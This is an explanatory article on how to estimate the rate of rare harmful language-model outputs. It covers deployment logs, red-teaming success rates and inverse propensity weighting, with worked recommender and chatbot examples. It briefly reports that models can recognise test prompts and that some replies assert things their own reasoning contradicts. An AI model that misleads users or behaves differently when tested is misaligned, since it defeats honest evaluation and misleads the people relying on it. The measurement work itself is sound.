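# Estimating how often language models produce rare harmful outputs: inverse propensity weighting, deployment logs and red-teaming

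## What rate is being estimated, and what does a log record?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. It builds the reply a fragment at a time and draws each fragment at random from a list of likely ones, so the same prompt can get different replies. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models. Developers train the models to refuse dangerous requests and to deal honestly with users, and the training mostly works. Harmful replies, such as usable instructions for a weapon or a lie about what the model has just done, are rare. Their rate is hard to measure because nobody can read all the traffic and a small sample will usually contain no harmful replies.

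Evidence about how often language models produce rare harmful outputs comes from deployment logs and red-teaming. A deployment log stores real users' prompts and the model's replies, nearly all of which are ordinary. Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for prompts that make a model misbehave. It finds many harmful outputs but doesn't show how often real users would type the prompts that produced them. Inverse propensity weighting is a statistical method for correcting unrepresentative samples. It weights each recorded case in proportion to one divided by its propensity, which is the probability that the case would enter the record. Recommender systems, which choose the films or products to show a customer, use the method because their logs cover only what customers saw. Whether it can also measure how often a language model does harm depends first on how that rate is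 defined.

### What a deployment log holds

Labs usually cannot share real conversations with outside researchers, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog. The best public view of a log's contents is WildChat, a dataset whose makers gave people free access to a chatbot in exchange for permission to collect their transcripts anonymously. The WildChat-4.8M release covers April 2023 to July 2025. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which analyses the 37,845 conversations from Australia, each entry contains both sides of the conversation in full, the model's name, the time, the number of turns, the language, the output of an automatic moderation check, and the request's country, state and scrambled IP address.

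None of those fields reliably shows whether a reply did harm, and the moderation result is only one program's estimate. Calculating a harm rate from a log therefore requires a judge, meaning a person or model that labels each reply as harmful or not under a stated policy. The rate depends on the judge and its settings. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that gives each reply one of five scores from 0 to 1, and counted replies scoring 0.75 or above as harmful. A cut-off of 0.5 would have given the same or higher figures.

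A log also omits some users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. OpenAI's public usage statistics, *Signals individual data*, cover accounts that individuals manage and omit enterprise customers and the coding product Codex, so OpenAI says they probably understate business and technical use. A harm rate from either source describes only the traffic in that source, so anyone reporting the rate should say which traffic it covers.

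The prompt mix, meaning how often each kind of prompt occurs in a body of traffic, is mostly mundane. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of them. But a conversation's topic doesn't show whether it is dangerous. A student's chemistry question and a disguised request for a nerve agent could both count as information-seeking, so nobody can work out the share of attacks from the topic shares.

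The mix of uses and users also changes over time. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. More recently, OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reported that multimedia was the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reported that people over 35 were sending a growing share of messages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that individual use also changes, with users having tried twice as many distinct kinds of task six months after signing up as in their first four weeks.

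### The harm rate as a sum

A log typically holds one reply to each prompt, which gives little information about what else the model might have written. The underlying quantity is the per-prompt harm probability, the chance that a reply sampled from the model for a fixed prompt is harmful.

Angell and colleagues measured how much harmful behavior is missed by checking only one reply per request. They gave five openly available models with safety training 313 plainly harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks (wordings built to get around a model's refusals). When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next fragment of text, it gave harmful replies to five of the requests (1.6%). When the team randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five models, the figure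 rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

The judge's mistakes could account for some of that rise. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, and each request gets 10,000 replies, it would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of requests. But the same judge flagged fewer than a fifth of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the rise. For many prompts, the probability of harm is small but not zero.

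The harm rate is the share of replies, in a stated body of traffic, that break the stated policy. It combines the per-prompt probabilities with the prompt mix:

*H* = Σ *p*(*x*) · *h*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of traffic that prompt *x* makes up, *h*(*x*) is its per-prompt harm probability, and the sum runs over every prompt that users send. "Prompt" means everything the model receives before it replies, including the earlier turns of the conversation. Users determine *p*, while the model and the judge determine *h*, so the same model can have a much higher harm rate on a forum for hackers than in a homework app.

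Almost no long prompt occurs twice, so analysts group prompts and use *h* for a group's average harm probability. Prompts in the same group can have very different probabilities. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request can shift its harm probability by several orders of magnitude.

### A running example

Suppose a chatbot receives three kinds of prompt. Everyday prompts are requests for recipes, code and cover letters. Sensitive prompts touch on drugs, weapons or self-harm, but the user isn't trying to make the chatbot misbehave. Attacks are attempts to make the chatbot break its policy. The figures below are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

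| Kind of prompt | Share of traffic | Harm probability | Harms per 100,000 replies of all kinds | Share of all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 98.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.099 | 8.2% |
| Sensitive | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.100 | 8.3% |
| Attack | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 1.000 | 83.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.199 | 100% |

The harm rate is 1.2 per 100,000 replies. Attacks make up a thousandth of the traffic but cause 83% of the harm, so an analyst who excluded them as outliers would report 0.2 per 100,000, a sixth of the true rate. Most of the statistical difficulty with rare harms arises because the traffic that causes most of the harm is also the traffic a random sample is least likely to include.

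A rate of 1.2 per 100,000 matters at the scale of a large chatbot. The latest company count of daily messages is from August 2025, when ChatGPT users were sending more than three billion a day, according to a CNBC report relayed in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*. The number is probably higher now, since Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) gives 1.2 billion active users. At three billion messages a day, with one reply to each, the example's rate would produce about 36,000 harmful replies a day, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nearly 3,000 of them would go to people who asked an everyday question.

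A developer who tested the same model on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from the same traffic would see no harm about 89% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes the same mismatch between evaluations of a few thousand examples and deployments that may handle billions of queries a day. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that happens once in ten million conversations, which a test of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of catching. At the same frequency per reply, three billion replies a day would contain 300 such failures.

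### Five quantities that share a name

People ask how often a model does harm and mean at least five different things.

**The rate in last month's traffic** is the number of harmful replies users received divided by the total number of replies. In principle, a judge with enough time could find it without any theory by checking every reply. It can differ slightly by chance from *H*, the rate the model would average over endless repetitions of the same month.

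**A new model's rate on the same prompts** uses the same *p* but a new *h*. Developers want to know this rate shortly before a release. Deployment simulation estimates it by deleting the old model's last reply from logged conversations and having the new model write a replacement. In the running example, suppose a successor responds harmfully to 1 in 200 attacks, half the old model's rate, but to 1 in 1,000 sensitive prompts, which is higher than the old rate. On last month's prompts, its overall harm rate is 1.6 per 100,000, a third higher than its predecessor's.

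**The rate under next month's prompts** also requires a new *p* in the formula, because users change what they ask once the new model is out. If attacks grow from 0.1% to 0.2% of traffic at the expense of everyday prompts, the successor's rate rises from 1.6 to 2.1 per 100,000. OpenAI lists product changes, new tools, world events and the seasons among the factors that can make old traffic unrepresentative of new traffic. This rate cannot be determined from last month's logs, because next month's prompts do not exist yet.

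**The success rate of attackers** is the share of attack attempts that draw a harmful reply, and it is the usual headline figure from red-teaming. In the example it falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 between the two models, while the harm rate on the same prompts rises. This can happen because the attackers' success rate counts only attacks, and most of the successor's harmful replies are to prompts that aren't attacks. The figure also depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Suppose each attack has the same 1% chance of working on every try. A team that tries each attack once will report 1%, while a team that tries each one a hundred times and records a success if any try works will report about 63% for the same model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack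 is stronger, rest on success rates that aren't comparable or on measurements of low validity.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, say that most evaluations give limited evidence about how often bad behaviour will occur in use, because the test prompts cover too little and do not represent real traffic, and models can generally recognise them as tests. A developer who wants to know whether a model can fail at all should still use the hardest prompts available, but the resulting percentage is not the rate at which the model fails in real traffic.

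**The chance of at least one harm in *N* replies** is the figure to use when a single failure would be a catastrophe. If replies are independent, it equals 1 − (1 − *H*)^*N*. At the example's original rate, it is about 1% for a thousand replies, 70% for 100,000 and 95% for 250,000. It is easy to confuse with the expected number of harms, *N* × *H*. Angell and colleagues confuse the two in a footnote about a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. The expected count is one harm a day, and they treat the chance of at least one harm as roughly equal to that count. This approximation works only when the count is far below one. Here the chance is 63%, so more than a third of days would have no harm.

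Harmful outputs are probably not independent, because an attacker who finds a prompt that works will send it again. At a given average rate, this clustering makes harm-free stretches more common and bad days worse. Anthropic instead studies the tail by estimating how high the harm probability of the single worst prompt rises as the number of queries grows. That probability can become alarmingly high while the average over all traffic stays tiny.

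### Two ways for an estimate to go wrong

Whichever quantity is being estimated, the estimate can be wrong because of variance or bias. Variance is the scatter between one sample and the next, and it shrinks with more data. A random sample of 100,000 replies from the example's traffic would contain 1.2 harms on average, but about 30% of such samples would contain none and about 12% would contain three or more, giving an apparent rate of at least 3 per 100,000.

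Bias is error that does not shrink as the sample grows. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, an error rate low enough for most purposes. It then adds 10 false harms per 100,000 replies to the 1.2 real ones, however many replies it judges.

The way replies get into the log can also bias it. OpenAI's analysis covered only users who let the company use their data, and someone planning an attack has a reason to switch that setting off. If attackers allow it half as often as everyone else, attacks make up 0.05% of the log instead of 0.1%, and even a perfect judge reading every line would find a harm rate of 0.7 per 100,000 when the true rate is 1.2. An analyst who knew both opt-in rates could correct the estimate by giving each logged attack twice the weight of any other prompt.

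## How does inverse propensity weighting correct a recommender's log?

Giving each logged attack double weight is a small example of inverse propensity weighting. Recommender systems need the same correction on a far larger scale. A film gets into a person's log either because the site recommended it or because the person went looking for it. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Recommendations as Treatments* that both routes favour items likely to do well. People mostly watch and rate films they like, and an advertising system mostly shows the advertisements it scores as promising. A plain average over the log therefore measures how people respond to items already chosen to suit them.

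### A worked case

Suppose a website has two items, A and B, and 1,000 visitors. It shows each visitor one item at random, choosing A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1.

| Item | Visitors who saw it | Clicks | Click rate | Propensity | Weight per click | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90 | 10% | 0.9 | 1.11 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.1 | 10 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 120 | 12% | | | 400 |

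The raw click rate of 12% correctly describes what happened on the site, but it is a poor guide to how appealing the two items are, because nine records in ten concern A. The log holds outcomes for only half of the 2,000 possible pairs of visitor and item. Inverse propensity weighting counts each click on A as 1/0.9 clicks and each click on B as 1/0.1. The weighted total is 400 clicks across 2,000 pairs, or 20%, which is the average of the two items' true click rates, 10% and 30%.

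### The estimator and its proof

Number the pairs from 1 to *N*. Let *y*ⱼ be the outcome of pair *j* (1 for a click, 0 for none), let *P*ⱼ be its propensity, and let *O*ⱼ be 1 if the log contains the pair and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate of the average outcome is

(1/*N*) Σ *O*ⱼ · *y*ⱼ / *P*ⱼ

The proof that this estimate is unbiased treats the outcomes as fixed, so only *O*ⱼ is random. Since *O*ⱼ equals 1 with probability *P*ⱼ and 0 otherwise, its average over many repetitions is *P*ⱼ. The *j*th term therefore averages *P*ⱼ · *y*ⱼ / *P*ⱼ = *y*ⱼ. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the estimate averages (1/*N*) Σ *y*ⱼ, the true mean over all pairs.

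That last step holds even if the *O*ⱼ are dependent, as they are in the worked case, where a visitor who sees A cannot also see B. The division fails if any *P*ⱼ is zero, and the cancellation fails if the analyst divides by anything other than the true propensity. An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value. Weighting usually adds variance, and here a single click on B moves the estimate nine times as far as a click on A.

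### Variants

Analysts often divide by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*, which gives the self-normalised estimate. Suppose that by chance 120 visitors see B and 880 see A, with the same click rates as before. The plain estimate rises to 22.9%, because there are more clicks on B and they have large weights. The weights now sum to more than 2,000, so dividing by their sum lowers the estimate to 21.0%. Schnabel and colleagues note that this version often has lower variance but a small bias.

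In this case, an analyst who estimated the propensities from the log would do even better. The observed shares are 0.88 and 0.12, and dividing by those gives exactly 20%. In one of Schnabel and colleagues' simulations, estimated propensities also sometimes did better than the true ones.

A recommender team usually wants to know how a new system would do. Call the rule that sets each item's chance of being shown a policy, and write π₀(*a*|*x*) for the old policy's probability of showing item *a* to a user with characteristics *x*, and π(*a*|*x*) for the new policy's. With *r* for the outcome of each of *n* log records, the estimate of the new policy's average outcome is

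(1/*n*) Σ *r* · π(*a*|*x*) / π₀(*a*|*x*)

The ratio, called an importance weight, is the record's probability under the distribution of interest divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. If the new policy shows B to 80% of visitors, each click on A has a weight of 0.2/0.9 and each click on B a weight of 0.8/0.1. The estimate is 26%, which is what the new policy would achieve. The first calculation is the special case in which the policy shows both items equally often, which gives an estimate of 20%.

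The doubly robust version adds a model that predicts outcomes. It starts from the prediction *ŷ*ⱼ for every pair, recorded or not, and uses weighting only to correct the model's mistakes:

(1/*N*) Σ [ *ŷ*ⱼ + *O*ⱼ · (*y*ⱼ − *ŷ*ⱼ) / *P̂*ⱼ ]

Here *P̂*ⱼ is the analyst's estimate of the propensity. Suppose the model correctly predicts 10% for A but predicts only 20% for B, so its predictions average 15%. The 100 visitors who saw B clicked ten more times than predicted. Each of those ten clicks has a weight of 10, so together they add 100 clicks over 2,000 pairs, which raises the estimate to 20%. If the predictions are right but the propensities are wrong, the prediction errors average out to zero, so dividing them by the wrong propensities hardly changes the estimate. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) proved in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* that the estimate is accurate when either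 the outcome model or the model of the past policy is good.

### From farm surveys to search advertising

The basic estimator is much older than recommender systems. Survey statisticians call it the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after Horvitz and Thompson's *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (1952). According to de Waal and Scholtus's *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* (2023), it was important because it showed that a sample can give unbiased results even when some units were more likely to be selected than others, as long as each unit's chance of selection is known and above zero.

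That freed statisticians to sample unequally on purpose. Penn State's course page *Unequal Probability Sampling* gives the example of counting job openings in a city. Most firms are small, so a simple random sample will consist mostly of small firms, but the total depends heavily on the large ones. It is better to oversample the large firms and then give them less weight in the estimate.

The same page gives an example with three farms that grow 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, a total of 42. A surveyor makes two draws, favouring the biggest farm, and may draw the same farm twice. The farms' chances of appearing in the sample are 51%, 36% and 75%. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate averages exactly 42 across all possible samples, but the individual estimates range from 17 to 55 and none equals 42.

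To get known probabilities like those a surveyor sets, a company has to add randomness to its running system. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) did this with advertising on Microsoft's search engine Bing, in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*. They wanted to know what would happen if Bing changed the reserve, the minimum score an advertisement needs to appear above the search results instead of at the side. For five weeks, on a slice of traffic, they multiplied the reserves for each results page by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 on 95% of pages. This gave them 22 million pages, each with a multiplier whose probability they knew. To predict the effect of lower reserves, they gave more weight to the pages that had drawn low multipliers.

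They then checked the prediction on a second slice of traffic of the same size, with reserves about 18% lower. The measured numbers of advertisements, clicks and revenue closely matched the weighted estimates. The uncertainty grew sharply for reserves outside the range that the random multipliers had covered. Randomizing the reserves slightly increased the number of advertisements above the results but did not significantly change clicks or revenue.

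This is about the strongest evidence the method can have, because it compares a weighted estimate with a direct measurement of the same quantity. But Bottou and colleagues had chosen the random numbers themselves, and they asked only what would have happened if users and advertisers had not reacted to the change.

### Film ratings, songs and coats

In most recommender data, users decide for themselves what to watch and rate, so nobody knows the propensities. Schnabel and colleagues applied weighting to this problem, starting with a simulation in which they knew every rating and propensity. They took MovieLens 100K, a public set of 100,000 ratings of 1,683 films by 944 users, and used a statistical model to fill in every missing rating. They then hid 95% of the completed table, mimicking how people choose what to rate. A rating of four or five stars was four times as likely to stay visible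 as a three-star rating, and 64 times as likely as a one-star rating.

Next they scored some deliberately flawed predictors. One predicted five stars for some films that deserved one star. Another made the much milder mistake of predicting five stars for the same number of films that deserved four. The table gives each predictor's average error in stars, with estimates averaged over 50 random samples of visible ratings.

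| Predictor | True error | Raw estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes one-star films for five-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Mistakes four-star films for five-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The raw averages rank the predictors in the wrong order. One-star ratings rarely appear in the visible data, so the worse predictor's mistakes barely affect its average. Four-star ratings are common, so the better predictor's milder mistakes get several times the weight they should. Weighting recovers both true errors. For the worse predictor, the weighted estimate varied about seven times as much from sample to sample as the raw one, but this variation was still small compared with the raw estimate's bias.

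To test the weights on real data, Schnabel and colleagues needed ratings of items that users had not chosen themselves. A Yahoo music dataset has over 300,000 ratings of songs that users chose, plus a test set in which 5,400 users each rated ten random songs. For a second dataset, the team paid 290 people to shop for a coat in a mock online store and then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. On each dataset, they trained a standard rating predictor on the self-selected ratings, with and without weights, and tested it on the random ones. Weighting reduced the average squared error from 1.891 to 0.989 for songs and from 1.202 to 1.093 for coats.

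The gain on the songs is much larger, possibly in part because the team used 5% of the random ratings to help estimate those propensities. For the coats, they had only facts about the shoppers and the coats, such as age, gender, colour and whether the store was promoting the item. Both tests show that weights help to train a better predictor, which is slightly different from what a harm rate requires. Only the simulation checks whether a weighted average of self-selected data matches the true average.

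### When the propensities are wrong

Schnabel and colleagues also worked out how far the estimate goes astray if the analyst uses *P̂*ⱼ when the true propensity is *P*ⱼ:

true average − average estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *y*ⱼ · (1 − *P*ⱼ / *P̂*ⱼ)

In the two-item example, suppose the analyst believes that the site showed A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. By the formula, the estimate is then 13.1% instead of 20%, an error of 6.9 percentage points and barely better than the raw 12%. Pairs with an outcome of zero contribute nothing to the error, however wrong their propensities are. But if nearly all the clicks came from one group of pairs, and the analyst's propensity for that group were twice the true one, the estimate would be about half of what it should be.

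Small propensities produce the largest weights, so errors in them matter most, but they are also the hardest to estimate. In *Uncertainty-Aware Instance Reweighting for Off-Policy Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues estimated the old policy's probabilities from KuaiRec, a video recommender's log. The less often an item appeared in the log, the lower its estimated probability and the more uncertain that estimate. In one of their three synthetic tests, a recommender trained with estimated propensities did slightly worse than one trained with no correction, with 55.2% of its top five suggestions being good against 55.5%. With the true propensities, the figure was 55.9%.

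Schnabel and colleagues had more encouraging results. In their simulation, weighting never did worse than the raw average, even with badly estimated propensities. However, the simulated propensities depended only on the rating, and their estimation model assumed this. Real users' choices are unlikely to fit that assumption so well.

### Hidden causes

Besides accurate propensities, causal methods of this kind usually need three other assumptions, which Luo, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) list in *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation*. The first is that showing an item to one person does not change how anyone else responds. The second is overlap, which means that every case that matters had some chance of entering the log. If the website never showed B, the plain estimate would be 5% instead of 20%, because B's clicks would be missing from the sum. The third is that nothing outside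 the analyst's information influences both whether a case enters the log and how it turns out. Unlike overlap, this assumption cannot be checked against the data.

Bottou and colleagues illustrate this with a medical study of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery worked for 78% of patients and a less invasive procedure for 83%. But doctors had given the less invasive procedure mostly to patients with small stones, who do better under either treatment. Open surgery succeeded more often both among patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and among those with large stones (73% against 69%).

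Weighting corrects this if the records include stone size. Surgeons operated on 87 of the 357 patients with small stones and 263 of the 343 with large ones. Using those shares as propensities gives weighted success rates of 83% for surgery and 78% for the other procedure, the reverse of the raw figures. If the records left out stone size, every patient would appear to have had an even chance of either treatment. Weighting would then return the misleading raw figures, 78% for surgery and 83% for the other procedure, with no sign of the error.

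*The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) argues that the hidden cause in recommender data is often the old recommender, because it determined which items each user was likely to see. Jeunen and London (2023) simulated this in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*. In their simulation, one item pleases 70% of all users, while a niche item pleases every member of a minority and nobody else. The old system has data on who belongs to the minority and usually picks the right item for each user, but the analyst has only the items and the outcomes.

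If 400 of 1,000 users are in the minority and the system picks correctly 90% of the time, it shows the niche item to 360 people who like it and 60 who don't. The analyst sees that 420 of the 1,000 users got the niche item, uses a propensity of 0.42, and concludes that 86% of all users would like it, when the true figure is 40%. An analyst who acted on this estimate would replace an item that 70% of people like with one that 40% like. In Jeunen and London's runs, with two million samples each, weighting with estimated propensities kept leading to the wrong item until the old system's choices were close to random.

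More data would not have helped, and neither would the usual checks. One common test is whether the weights average 1 across all users, as they should. These weights pass, because 420 records with a weight of 1/0.42 each add up to 1,000, the number of users. Jeunen and London proved that this test always passes when the analyst estimates propensities by counting and ignores the hidden cause.

A doubly robust estimate is biased too, because a prediction model fitted to the same records would also predict that 86% of people like the niche item. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) expresses the bias of both estimators as a covariance. For plain weighting, the covariance is between the quantity being averaged and an indicator of being recorded (1 if recorded, 0 if not) divided by the propensity. It is zero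 only if being recorded and that quantity are unrelated after the analyst has accounted for everything in the data.

It is hard to say how much this matters in practice, for the same reason that it is hard to detect. In *Reconsidering Learning Objectives in Unbiased Recommendation with Unobserved Confounders*, Xiao, Chen and Wang (2023) think the assumption is unrealistic for most recommenders, because friends' influence, public opinion and users' finances affect what people choose and what they think of it but rarely appear in a log. They also say that weighting and doubly robust methods perform poorly compared with newer techniques, though the comparison is not quite even because many of the newer techniques also train on randomly assigned ratings.

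### Recorded probabilities and random ratings

A company can remove this problem for its own system's choices by recording the probability it used each time it showed an item. In the niche-item example, those probabilities are 0.9 for members of the minority and 0.1 for everyone else. Dividing the 360 satisfied users in the log by 0.9 gives 400 out of 1,000, the correct 40%. The analyst does not need to know who belongs to the minority, because the recorded probabilities already reflect membership.

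A model can learn the wrong click rates from a log that contains every relevant fact if it ignores a user characteristic that influenced the recommendations. In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025), Merkov, Rohde and colleagues at the advertising firm Criteo simulated a team that adds a user characteristic to its recommender and later drops it to save engineering effort. The team then trains a simpler model on the log from the day when the characteristic still influenced recommendations, and this model misjudges click rates and picks worse items. The error lasts a day in this simulation. In an A/B test, which assigns users at random to one of two systems, it lasts as long as the test if both systems learn from a shared log. Merkov and colleagues note that correct propensities avoid the problem.

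The system can record probabilities for its own decisions, but not for users' choices. The standard reply to the objection about hidden causes is to collect a few random ratings. If 100 randomly chosen users rated the niche item, about 40 would like it, give or take five, which is enough to show that the estimate of 86% is badly wrong. But random ratings are expensive, and Li and colleagues point out that they spoil the experience of the users who have to give them.

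Several methods use the random ratings only to tune the propensities. Li and colleagues show that this leaves some bias, because propensities based only on observed characteristics cannot account for unobserved ones. Their method adds another set of weights and requires the average error in the weighted log to match the average error in the random ratings. This makes sense for training a recommender, which needs far more data than the random ratings supply. Using it to estimate one overall average would be circular, because the random ratings alone would determine the answer.

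### How the method holds up in current use

Recommender companies still use weighting, mostly alongside live tests. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) explains that the ordinary A/B test is a special case of weighting, in which the propensity is the probability the company set for landing in each group. Jeunen shows that also using the systems' own probabilities of showing each item can make the test more precise. If both systems would have shown a user the same item, that user's response contains no information about which system is better, so its weight is zero.

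According to *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026), weighted estimates from old logs are far less accurate than live A/B tests, and companies typically use the estimates for a first screening and base the final decision on a live test.

Netflix, for example, chooses which artwork each member sees for a film or series, and has published both offline estimates and live results for the same changes. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, describe a small share of traffic in which a randomised policy picks the artwork and logs the exact probability of each pick. In their experience, these exact propensities matter more than anything else in making offline estimates track live results.

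The team tested three changes: giving the model information about what each image looks like, merging five models for different artwork formats into one, and doing both. The combination did best in the weighted estimates, with gains of 5.7%, 1.7% and 1.1% on three formats and almost no change on the other two. In A/B tests lasting at least four weeks, only the combination had a significant effect.

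The offline estimates did not predict the size of the live gains. The combination's live gain was 0.127% on Netflix's main measure of how well members discover things to watch. Merging the models without the image information had shown weighted offline gains of 2.2% and 1.7% on two formats, but the live test found no significant improvement. Part of the gap arises because the offline figures are for separate formats, while the live figure covers the whole service. A team choosing between models only needs the estimates to rank them correctly, but an estimated harm rate has to be accurate to be useful.

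## Does the same correction apply to a chatbot's log?

A complete chatbot log needs no correction if the analyst wants the harm rate in last month's traffic. A recommender's log needs weighting because it lacks many of the outcomes the analyst wants to average. In the two-item example, the average covered 2,000 pairs of visitor and item, and half of those pairs never happened. A harm rate averages only over replies the chatbot gave, so when the log contains all of them, the rate is the harmful share of the log.

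The gaps in a recommender's log are also hard to interpret. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes work on click data in which a missing click may mean that the user disliked the item or never saw it. A complete chat log has no such gaps, because it contains a reply to every prompt and a judge can label every reply.

The importance-weight formula also shows that no correction is needed, because the analyst is asking about the model that wrote the logged replies, on the prompts it actually received. With the prompt as *x* and the reply as *a*, the old and new policies are identical, so their ratio is 1 for every record and the weighted average becomes a plain one. This holds even though a chat log records only one of an enormous number of possible replies to each prompt, much as a website's log records only the outcome for the item it showed.

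### Why common prompts should dominate

Suppose the chatbot in the running example logs ten million replies. About 9.89 million of them answer everyday prompts, 100,000 answer sensitive prompts and 10,000 answer attacks. On average, the log will contain 120 harmful replies, or 1.2 per 100,000, which is the true rate. Everyday prompts make up 98.9% of the log because they make up 98.9% of the traffic, which is also their weight in the definition of *H*.

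Their dominance does make the harm hard to find, but this is a problem of variance, and reading more replies reduces it.

Williams and colleagues measure how often OpenAI's released models give bad replies by counting them in a sample of real traffic and dividing by the sample size, without weights. For GPT-5.4, they found that 3.7 replies per 100,000 gave unsafe help on self-harm, 110 contained disallowed sexual content, and 322 presented something as true although the model's own reasoning indicated otherwise.

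Recommendation platforms also give more weight to items that are seen more often when they measure harm. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the image-sharing site Pinterest, defines prevalence as the share of a day's views that went to content breaking a given policy. Google's *Transparency Report* describes a similar figure for YouTube, which reviewers estimate from a sample of views. Suppose 10 of a site's 1,000 posts break the rules, but they get only 20 of its 100,000 views. Then 1% of posts break the rules, but they account for only 0.02% of views, which is the figure that reflects what users saw.

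### The inverse-frequency mistake

An analyst who knows weighting from recommender research may still want to give rare prompts large weights. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* reports that propensities in that field are often based on an item's popularity, and Schnabel and colleagues mention an earlier method, by Steck, that used popularity as a stand-in for propensity. That shortcut is reasonable for film ratings, because people are more likely to rate a popular film and the analyst wants an average in which every film counts equally.

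A complete chat log includes every reply with probability 1. A prompt's frequency in the log shows how often users send it, which is part of the rate being estimated. Dividing by that frequency gives the following result for the log of ten million replies.

| Kind of prompt | Logged replies | Harmful replies | Weight (1 / share of log) | Weighted replies | Weighted harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
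| Everyday | 9,890,000 | 9.9 | 1.01 | 10,000,000 | 10 |
| Sensitive | 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Attack | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 119.9 | | 30,000,000 | 101,010 |

The weighted rate is 101,010 in 30 million, or 337 per 100,000, about 280 times the true rate. It would be correct for a chatbot whose users sent everyday prompts, sensitive prompts and attacks in equal numbers. A test set might have that mix, but a real chatbot's traffic is unlikely to. Attacks account for 99% of the weighted harm, so the weighted rate is roughly a third of the attackers' success rate.

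The weighted rate also depends on how the analyst sorts the prompts, even though the sorting doesn't affect users. Splitting the everyday prompts into three groups, for recipes, code and cover letters, lowers the rate to 202 per 100,000. If the analyst instead splits the attacks into ten types that all work equally often, the rate rises to 834.

Equal weighting can even rank two models in the wrong order. In the running example, attacks succeed half as often against the successor model, but it does harm on 1 in 1,000 sensitive prompts. Equal weighting gives it a harm rate of 200 per 100,000, compared with 337 for its predecessor. Its actual rate on the same traffic is higher than its predecessor's, at 1.6 per 100,000 compared with 1.2. A developer who relied on the weighted figures to choose between them would release the more harmful model.

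### Where a chat log does need weights

Weights become necessary when the logged and labelled replies differ from the replies the analyst wants to know about. They can differ because the prompts are different, because the model is different, or because the judge has labelled only some of the log. A logged reply's full weight is the product of a correction for each:

weight = [*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)] · [π(*a*|*x*) / π₀(*a*|*x*)] · [1 / *s*(*x*, *a*)]

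Here *p*(*x*) is the prompt's share of the log and *q*(*x*) its share of the traffic of interest. The old model gives reply *a* with probability π₀(*a*|*x*) and the new model with probability π(*a*|*x*). The evaluator selects the logged reply for labelling with probability *s*(*x*, *a*). To estimate the harm rate, the analyst adds up the weights of the replies labelled harmful and divides by the number of replies in the log.

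Suppose a logged attack drew a harmful reply. Attacks will make up 0.2% of next month's traffic, up from 0.1% last month, the new model is half as likely to give that reply, and the evaluator labels one in ten of the logged attacks. The reply's weight is 2 × 0.5 × 10 = 10, so it counts as ten replies. If the analyst wants last month's rate for last month's model, and the evaluator has labelled every reply, all three factors equal 1.

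The three parts differ in how well anyone can know them.

| Part of the weight | Who knows the probabilities | Source of randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt mix | Usually nobody, so the analyst estimates them | Users choose their own prompts; only the company's sampling of the log is random |
| Model's reply | The developer, who can calculate them from the two models | The old model drew its reply at random |
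| Labelling | The evaluator, who set them | The evaluator's random draw |

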